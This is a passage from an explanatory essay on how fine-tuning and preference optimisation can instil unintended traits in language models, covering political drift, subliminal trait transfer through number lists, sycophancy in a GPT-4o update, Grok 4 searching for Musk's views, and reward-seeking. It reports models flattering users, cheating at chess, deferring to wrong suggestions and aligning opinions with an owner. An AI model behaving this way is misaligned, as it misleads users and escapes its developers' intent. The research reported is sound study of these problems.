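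Graham and colleagues then looked for extreme views. They wrote 85 prompts probing hard-right views and 85 probing hard-left ones, many of them leading, and had a model score the answers from 0 to 1. They also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and counted the extreme answers.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
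|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Right-coded musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-coded musical taste | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |

The balanced data raised the score on hard-right prompts as much as the right-leaning data did. Leading prompts may therefore draw extreme answers from a model after almost any fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. Answers to the open questions are better evidence of a persona, because the balanced model never gave an extreme answer to them, while the model that had learned to prefer country music did so about half the time.

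The balanced control also moved right on the ordinary topics, by only about 0.05 on average. GPT-4.1 leans left, so answers that a person would call balanced are to the right of what it would otherwise have written. A dataset can therefore look neutral to the people who wrote it and still push a particular model in one direction.

A repeat with Google's smaller open model Gemma-3 gave weaker and less consistent results, though the direction of the effect held up better than its size. On the judged measure, left-leaning economics moved the model by +0.087 and right-leaning economics by −0.039, but balanced data moved it further right than the right-leaning data did, by −0.060. On the forced choices, the datasets fell in the expected order: Gemma-3 picked the left-wing option 39% of the time originally, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training.

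Developers could easily cause such a shift by accident. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace questions, answered in the style of a diversity-minded human resources consultant, produced 90% of the average shift caused by training on left-leaning economics. Right-leaning answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance produced 73% of the shift caused by training on right-leaning economics. Mixing in an equal number of generic examples removed only about half of the left-wing shift. An ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the problem, because the politically trained models scored within one percentage point of the original on school mathematics.

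Two of the datasets are particularly relevant to a ban on imitating a style. The model trained on the classical music snob dataset became more right-wing about relationships but more left-wing about the environment. This mix looks more like the views of a particular sort of professor than a position on a political scale. Another dataset kept its food safety facts accurate and changed only the tone, to that of a polished wellness magazine. The model trained on it picked up some of the beliefs that usually accompany that tone, becoming more credulous about health, religion and even architecture. Its score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

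### How far a persona spreads

Developers would like to predict how much of a persona will appear outside the subject it was trained on. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models, including Qwen and Llama models, to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with the user. They trained each persona on one subject, such as medicine, then counted how often it appeared on that subject and on others, such as home repairs.

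Plotted directly, such rates tend to follow a curve because neither can go below 0% or above 100%. The researchers straightened it with the *probit* transform, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. After this conversion, the two rates follow roughly a straight line:

probit(rate outside) ≈ α + β × probit(rate inside).

The slope β describes how strongly the persona spreads outside the training domain as the model learns it. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, raising the persona's rate inside the training domain from 50% to 84% raises its rate outside from 31% to 50%.

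For a given pair of training and test subjects, all five models fell near the same line, despite differences in size, design and training settings. In the 14 pairs the researchers highlight, the line explained at least 90% of the variation. Models left out of the fit were harder to predict. For them, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for excessive agreement but 67% for unsafe advice. Some models also had different slopes. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other four ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

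Developers often try to prevent unwanted side effects with *regularisation*, which limits how much training can change a model. One technique, *weight decay*, pulls the model's weights (its internal numbers) towards zero. Another, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the largest Qwen model tested, neither changed the slopes for unsafe advice by more than 0.13. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less, which moved it back along the same line.

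The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 48 in this model. Compared with training every layer, training only the last three lowered the slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, by a median of 0.28. Across the five models, training on medical advice and testing on home repairs gave a slope of 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. A model could therefore learn the behaviour well in one domain but show less of it in others.

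This remedy did not work for excessive agreement, which spread almost fully whichever layers the researchers trained. The reason for the difference is unknown. Anyone trying to confine a learned manner of speaking would have to measure its spread directly, because it could spread like either persona in the study.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these experiments, a reader who knew what to look for could find the common cause in the examples. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the examples contain only numbers. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a "student" model on them. This training makes the student more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

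Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this could happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simple case shows the idea. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how much each output changes with each weight. The student still has the original weights. If it takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, that step is proportional to J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. Multiplying it by the teacher's own change gives

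Δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that produced the trait, even if x is a list of numbers and the trait concerns cats. If the student started from different weights, the product would include the student's own matrix and could be negative. The argument covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the final effect.

Experiments at first supported the condition that teacher and student must share starting weights. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original study a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues later found that shared weights make transfer stronger but are not strictly necessary. Their controls were students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same small model from the Pythia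 family, 97% of students named the teacher's preferred animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of only 0.8 points. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing only the starting weights gave no clear advantage over sharing neither the weights nor the training data.

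The size of the effect also depends heavily on the set-up. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised a Qwen model's rate of naming the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% by training it on numbers alone. Without the introductory instruction that the student had seen during training, the rate never exceeded 13.1%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, so they concluded that LoRA caused it. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full training, so LoRA isn't essential, although the two teams used different models and training settings.

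More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Related traits can transfer too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a teacher has one favourite colour, its student often becomes more likely to name related colours as well.

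Developers commonly train one model on another's outputs. If the earlier model had picked up a performer's manner, its successor might acquire some of it from text that never mentions the performer and doesn't sound like them. This would be a dependent likeness, and reading the successor's training data would not reveal it. The experiments are far from demonstrating this for a person's manner. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a favourite band, which is very different from passing on how its singer sounds, and their results were noisier than for animals.

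### When Grok looked up its owner's opinions

The controlled studies described here measure ideologies and general traits. Drift towards a named individual is less well measured and may be harder to produce by accident. If the training examples suggest a free-market economist, they fit thousands of people and do little to steer the model towards any one of them. Drift towards one person would require details that distinguish that person from others of the same type, or some other influence that steers the model towards them.

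In July 2025 a model did settle on one person, for a reason related to its own identity. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4, a new model from Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched online for Musk's position before giving an opinion. Asked about New York's mayoral election, it warned that one candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. It mentioned Musk for only some questions, and when reporters asked whether it was programmed to consult him, it said it was not.

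The technology blogger Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. He suggested that Grok had an odd sense of identity and, when asked for its opinions, looked for earlier statements by itself or its owner. xAI gave a similar explanation in a statement on 15 July, which Willison reproduced. It said that, when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, identifying itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, searched for what the company or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the model's standing instructions, its *system prompt*, and published the new version. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in the revised prompt that such behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was in progress.

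This is xAI's own account of an embarrassing episode, and the company did not identify which part of Grok's training had led to the behaviour. It planned to fix the model as well as the prompt, which suggests that the cause lay at least partly in training. If the account is right, nobody had to give Grok an example of agreeing with Musk, because a question about its opinions and information about who owned it were enough to single him out.

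The episode differs from the Sky case in that Grok matched Musk's opinions rather than how he sounds. It also looked those opinions up while answering, instead of drawing on a manner learned in its weights. But the episode complicates the question of intent. According to xAI, nobody at the company had wanted Grok to defer to Musk, yet the model's own reasoning aimed to match the views of the company and its owner. If a rule against deliberate mimicry covered opinions and counted the system's aims as well as its developers', Grok could have broken it without anyone at xAI intending the result.

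## How preference training can produce a style that nobody asked for

Developers can read the written examples they use for fine-tuning. Preference optimisation instead relies on judgments about which of two answers is better, usually given without reasons. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, short or pleasant in manner, and the training data look the same in each case. If many raters slightly favour the same manner, the model can end up with far more of it than any of them wanted.

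### From comparisons to a new model

Developers usually begin by asking people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score, so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

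where r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time.

Next, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Pushed too far, this produces strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

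The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure used for the auditions, and β is the penalty for each unit of it. When β is small, the model can diverge a lot for a modest gain in reward.

This problem has an exact solution. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, the best new probability is

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this p into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of the trained model from p. The first part is fixed. The divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when the trained model equals p, so that is the best the developer can do.

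Best-of-n selection also makes high-scoring answers more probable, but by a factor of at most n, while the exponential has no such limit. *Direct preference optimisation*, a popular shortcut, trains on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, but its derivation uses the same solution.

### A small preference and a large shift

Suppose the starting model's answers vary in how closely they resemble the target, and resemblance follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The reward rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of resemblance, and everything else that affects the reward is unrelated to resemblance. Nobody has told the raters about the target or asked them to judge resemblance.

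A coefficient of 0.2 is hard to notice. When two answers are otherwise equally good but differ by one standard deviation in resemblance, raters choose the one with the stronger resemblance 55% of the time. That answer would win about 55 of 100 such pairs, and 100 tosses of a fair coin give at least 55 heads 18% of the time.

Now let β be 0.1. The solution multiplies the probability of an answer with resemblance x by exp(0.2x/0.1), or exp(2x). The original bell curve is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and

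exp(−x²/2) · exp(2x) = exp(2) · exp(−(x − 2)²/2).

This is the same bell curve with its centre at 2. The average answer has moved two standard deviations towards the target, so half of all answers now lie beyond a point that only 2.3% passed before.

The model stops there because the penalty grows faster than the reward. Moving the average by d standard deviations gives a reward of 0.2d and a penalty of 0.1 × d²/2. A move of 2 gives a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. A move of 1 or 3 would give a net gain of only 0.15.

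In general, the shift is the coefficient divided by β. The table gives the share of answers that end up more than two standard deviations towards the target.

| β | Coefficient 0.05 (closer answer wins 51% of pairs) | Coefficient 0.2 (closer answer wins 55% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 98% |

An engineer who halves β to get more helpful answers therefore also doubles the shift towards the target, without changing a single comparison.

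As in the auditions, resemblance can increase even if the raters don't care about it. Suppose the reward depends only on warmth, with a coefficient of 0.4, and that warmth and resemblance have a correlation of 0.5 in the starting model's answers. At β = 0.1, warmth rises by four standard deviations and resemblance by half as much, which is again two. Here, though, a rater comparing two equally warm answers would not care which sounded more like the target.

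In real training, developers often stop before the model reaches the exact solution, and a reward model may misjudge answers far from those the raters saw. The shift also depends on the bell curve, since a model can't move four standard deviations towards a manner that it never produces. These complications could make the shift smaller or larger, but optimisation can still turn a preference too weak for a rater to notice into a habit that any user would notice.

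### Improvements that added up to flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. The company's written rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It thought the combination may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

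The formula shows how this can happen, at least for changes that act through the reward, because rewards add up inside the exponential. Suppose three changes each add 0.05 to the coefficient on flattery, with β at 0.1. Any one alone would move the average by half a standard deviation and put about 7% of answers beyond the two-standard-deviation mark, so a team that tested each change separately could reasonably approve all three. Together, they would move the average by 1.5 standard deviations and put about 31% of answers beyond that mark.

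OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it either. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide a launch specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. A ban on mimicry could fail in the same way if it existed only as a written rule and nobody measured likeness before release.

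### Words that raters prefer

Preference training can also favour single words, which are harder to recognise as a fault than sycophancy. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Using Meta's Llama model, they developed a way to identify words whose overuse might come from learning from human feedback. They then imitated the feedback process by asking participants to choose between variants of a text, and found that participants systematically preferred variants containing some of these words.

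Even a weak preference can make a word much more common. If a word is rare and the answers that contain it are otherwise typical, the formula multiplies its frequency by exp(d/β), where d is the extra reward for using it. At β = 0.1, a tenfold rise requires an extra reward of 0.23, and raters would then choose the answer with the word in only about 56% of otherwise equal pairs.

The experiment links overuse to human choices more directly than counting words in chatbot output could. It does not show why people prefer these words. They may think the words sound educated, or associate them with writing they respect. The participants were also substitutes for the people who had rated answers for Meta, and the two groups' tastes may have differed.

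### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI later traced a habit of this kind to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked for the word to be included in the checks. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

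This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. Mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

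The prompt accounted for some of this, since a playful character might well talk about goblins. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI wrote, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

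OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. For example, if a tic triples from one answer in 100 to three in 100 with the prompt, it might triple from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 without it. Those few extra cases would be easy to miss in testing, but they would still reach many people in a product as widely used as ChatGPT.

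Developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, and this feedback loop could carry the habit into later models. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

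OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to rely on an instruction in the coding tool Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning the creatures.

The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The reward favoured the words, and they spread during training as one would expect. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the suspected reward, which would have shown how much of the increase the reward caused. The drop after March is weaker evidence, because retiring the personality also removed a prompt that encouraged playful language.

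If the rewarded answers had contained a broadcaster's catchphrase instead of goblins, the same loop could have passed it on to a later model. An auditor would find the catchphrase in that model's fine-tuning data, but the reward that put it there would have been used to train an earlier model and might no longer exist.

### How a trait can spread without earning any reward

In the goblin case, the reward favoured the words themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows how a trait, which it calls a *hitchhiker*, can spread during *reinforcement learning* even if it has no effect on the reward. Reinforcement learning is the broader family of methods that train a model on scores for its own outputs. In a well-known example from animal breeding, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959, and within a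 few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

The mathematics takes three lines. Give each output a score s for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the output's probability. Probabilities must still add up to one, so the average of ω is one. The average trait after the step is the old average of ωs. The change is therefore

average of ωs − average of s = Cov(ω, s),

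where Cov is the *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. This is the selection part of the *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. For example, if 10% of answers contain a mannerism and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as probable, the covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, and the mannerism rises to 12%.

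The reward affects this equation only through ω. A trait spreads if the answers that have it become more probable, whatever the reason. The Price equation has another term for traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as a pattern inside the model. That term is unnecessary for a mannerism in a fixed piece of text.

Soubki and colleagues first built a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some answers had a trait correlated with quality that did not itself affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The trait could not appear if no answer had it to begin with.

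The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Another set of runs had no suggestions, and every run had 100 updates. To test deference, the researchers gave each trained model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether it changed its answer to match. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the other runs, the wrong suggestions had almost no effect.

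This result shows that a correct reward can teach deference. Unlike the trait in the simulation, however, deference itself helped earn rewards, because a small model that is poor at arithmetic does better by copying a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. Whether that affects what a process selected for is a separate question from whether the trait spread.

Another experiment came closer to true hitchhiking. The researchers trained a Qwen model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, without needing to know what the features meant. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally grew stronger, and those that initially accompanied wrong answers generally weakened. Most of this change happened within about five updates, though the model's accuracy continued to improve after that. A developer who looked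 only at the end of training could see that a trait had changed but not when.

The equation closely matched the measured changes in both experiments. This suggests that the method of measurement works, but it isn't evidence for a theory of training, because the equation is true by definition. The equation also can't predict changes, because a developer needs the model from after the update to calculate ω. It can show how much each step contributed to a change in a trait, provided that someone has thought to score that trait.

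Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, but the same condition limits this remedy. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 per standard deviation of resemblance would cancel the shift exactly. However, the developer would have to know which person to measure resemblance to, and OpenAI had no reason to list goblins as something to penalise.

### Why varied training may favour a general manner

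*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures those pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have been mostly qualitative. The team tested the framework on several training procedures and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what will score well and does that.

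*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate.

A calculation with invented numbers makes it plausible that training could reinforce a habit that helps slightly everywhere more than a trick that helps a lot in one environment. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets ten relevant updates. If each update raises the odds of the trick appearing by 20%, those odds grow about sixfold. A habit that helps everywhere gets all 1,000 updates, so its odds grow about 21,000-fold even if each update raises them by only 1%.

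A style can accompany an answer on any subject, so variety could reinforce it in the same way. If raters like a warm tone in recipes, tax advice and poems, every batch of comparisons pushes the model toward that tone. The prediction is about strategies for earning reward, so applying it to styles is an extension.

Reward-seeking could also lead a model to aim at a likeness that nobody asked for, much as Grok looked up Musk's opinions. If a model concluded that its raters enjoy assistants who sound like Samantha in *Her*, it might imitate her even though every rater wanted only a pleasant answer. The developer might find this aim in the model's written reasoning, or might not find it.

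### A general style or one person's

Flattery, "delve" and goblins, the documented cases, are all general styles rather than any one person's. None of the studies of them measured whether a model had come to sound like a named person. The worked example treats resemblance as a single number, so it does not distinguish a general style from a particular person's.

Suppose that ten independent features describe a voice, and that a model starts at the average on all of them while the target is two standard deviations away on each. Raters care about two of the features, warmth and richness, and training moves the model until it matches the target on both. Its overall distance from the target has fallen only from √40 to √32, or from 6.3 to 5.7. It has also moved just as far toward everyone else who is equally warm and rich, whatever their other eight features.

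Raters whose idea of a good assistant came from one performance might move the model closer to that performer on all ten features, because their small preferences about pitch, pace, humour and phrasing would all favour the same person. Each preference could be as weak as the 55% in the example.

The starting model also matters, because the exponential multiplies the probabilities that model already assigns. A model that has read thousands of pages by and about a famous writer can already produce something like their style, and a modest reward could make it common. An obscure writer has more protection, since a style the model almost never produces would need a much larger reward to become noticeable.

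## Whether the likeness was what the process selected for

A trait can become more common because it helped candidates get selected, or because the selected candidates happened to have it. OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality seems to have favoured the word "goblin" itself. In the mathematics experiment by Soubki and colleagues, patterns of internal activity grew stronger if they had accompanied correct answers, whether or not they had helped produce those answers. An actress who hears herself in a product will want to know whether the process favoured the likeness or just didn't remove it.

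### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to separate the two possibilities in 1984. As Sober (2010) describes it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, the toy contains a stack of discs with holes that are large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. The large balls inside are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom because they are small, and their colour makes no difference.

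Sober's terms for this are *selection for* and *selection of*. In a 1984 passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), he wrote that "'selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects". A process selects for a trait if having the trait causes candidates to do better. There is selection of a trait if candidates with it do better on average, whatever the reason. The toy therefore selects for smallness, but there is selection of both small balls and green ones.

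In the hypothetical audition of 400 voices, the panel selected for quality. Resemblance to the target came with quality but, like the green colour, did not affect who was chosen. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, by contrast, copying the suggested answers earned rewards, so the training selected for deference even though the researchers wanted only correct answers.

### Dolphins, sharks and wasps

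Biologists face a similar question when two species look alike. Dolphins and sharks both have streamlined bodies and a fin on the back, but dolphins descend from land mammals. Water slows every swimming animal in the same way, so each lineage evolved the shape separately, a process called *convergent evolution*. Selection favored a body that moves easily through water, and dolphins would probably look much the same if sharks had never existed. Two voices can likewise resemble each other independently when listeners simply like warmth and both speakers have it.

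In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species evolves to look like a harmful one. Many hoverflies, for example, have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. A bird that has been stung by a wasp avoids striped insects afterwards, including hoverflies. Without wasps, the stripes would not give this protection. Wasps therefore help cause the hoverfly's appearance, though no fly, bird or wasp intended it. In a dependent likeness, too, the original helps cause the resemblance without anyone intending it.

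The hoverfly's stripes protect it because wasps have them, so the resemblance itself was selected for over many generations. But during a single attack, the bird responds to the stripes. If every wasp turned blue overnight, an experienced bird would keep avoiding striped flies for a while. The stripes would stop protecting the flies only as young birds learned to avoid blue insects instead.

A casting panel whose taste comes from *Her* is like the experienced bird. It picks a husky tape because the voice is husky, and it would pick the same tape even if the film studio had replaced Samantha's voice that morning. An investigator who looks only at what the panel responded to in the room would therefore conclude that the likeness was a by-product, and would miss that the target helped form the panel's taste.

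Raters may also enjoy a voice because it reminds them of Samantha. The process then selects for resemblance, even if none of them is trying to produce an imitation.

### Fodor's objection

In a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether polar bears evolved through selection for being white or for matching their environment. In the Arctic, white bears match the snow and bears of other colours don't, so the same bears survive either way. An animal breeder could tell us which trait she was breeding for, but natural selection has no intentions. Fodor doubted that any theory of natural selection could distinguish selection for one trait from selection for the other.

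Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the objection in a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, in 2010. Sober reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. If there is selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanies it, it must be true that the first would have spread without the second, and that the second would not have spread without the first.
2. Only a mind that chose the first trait, or a law about which traits selection favours, could make this true.
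3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends too much on its circumstances.

They conclude that there is never selection for one of the two traits alone.

Sober accepts the first and third steps but not the rest. He argues that laws that depend on circumstances are still laws, and gives an example from the biologist Ronald Fisher. If mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, selection will favor producing daughters. Sober also doubts that a claim about one cause in one population needs a law to support it.

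His main reply is that "selection for" describes a cause, and people routinely separate causes that occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves accept that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient was responsible by drinking whisky without ice and then water with ice. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. A biologist could muffle the noise, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable each in turn in a laboratory.

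Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, quotes Fodor on a version of the toy in which only round marbles fit through the holes and all the round marbles are red. Fodor conceded that this version sorts by shape, because of how its mechanism works. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not settle which trait was selected for in the same way.

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher were harsher in the Boston Review, calling the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* "biologically irrelevant and philosophically confused" (from an extract posted by Little Green Footballs, *Boston Review on 'What Darwin Got Wrong'*). They took the book to claim that when traits occur together, there is no fact about which one causes success. In their replies to critics for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called that claim preposterous and denied making it. They agreed that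 an experimenter can suppress one trait and see what happens, but argued that natural selection can't, because it responds only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits.

They also thought Sober's definition made the theory circular. Biologists say that an animal has a trait because there was selection for it. If "selection for" only means that the trait caused success, they argued, the explanation is empty. This objection matters for the theory of evolution, but much less for a dispute over a voice. Both sides accept that there is a fact about which property helped a candidate win, and that people can investigate it. Unlike natural selection, an investigator can look inside the process and run experiments on it.

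Fodor's remark about breeders also applies to casting, where it is easier to tell what was selected for because an investigator can ask the panel what it wanted. Preference optimisation is an intermediate case, since its raters have minds but none of them chose the overall result.

### A voice in which warmth and resemblance coincide

Suppose that low pitch, breathiness and slow delivery make a voice sound both warm and like the target. It would then be hard to separate the two effects with the experiments that Sober describes. Muffling a heart doesn't affect its pumping, but removing the breathiness from a voice makes it both less warm and less like the target.

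The polar bear example suggests a way round this. Matching is a relation between the bear and its surroundings, so an experimenter can change the surroundings instead of the bear. On dark rock, the bear is still white but no longer matches. A voice's resemblance to the target is also a relation, and listeners who have never heard her can't respond to it. If they like the voice as much as other listeners do, its appeal probably doesn't depend on her. If they like it less, she may have contributed to its appeal, either because other listeners recognise her or because she shaped their idea of a pleasant voice. The comparison can therefore help to identify an independent likeness, but it can't show whether a dependent one was deliberate.

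In practice, warmth and resemblance are unlikely to coincide completely. For example, a particular rasp might identify the target without making anyone sound warmer. If a panel preferred voices with the rasp to equally warm voices without it, the panel was not choosing for warmth alone. Where no such feature exists and every chooser knows the target, choosing for warmth and choosing for resemblance would lead to the same choices, and only the choosers' reasons could distinguish them.

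### A formal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that doesn't rely on what the agent says. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

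People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these. Guaranteeing her just one wouldn't make keeping the money as good as giving. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good, and from which none could be left out. Alice intended every outcome in that set. She didn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with giving, because the set works without it.

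In this invented example, a panel chooses between two voices. Voice A resembles the target, and the panel gives its warmth 8 points. Voice B doesn't resemble the target, and the panel gives its warmth 6. A panel that cares about resemblance adds 1 point for it.

| What the panel values | A | B | B if it resembled the target | B if it were as warm as A | B with both | What the panel intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
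| Warmth only | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | Warmth |
| Resemblance only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Resemblance |
| Both | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Both |
| Both, and B costs less (worth 1 point) | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Warmth |

The first three answers agree with common sense. In the third row, B becomes as good as A only if it gains both properties, so the panel intended both. The last row is more surprising. The panel likes resemblance exactly as much as before, but B's lower fee makes up for the missing resemblance, so extra warmth alone would make B as good as A. The panel's liking for the target therefore no longer counts as part of what it intended.

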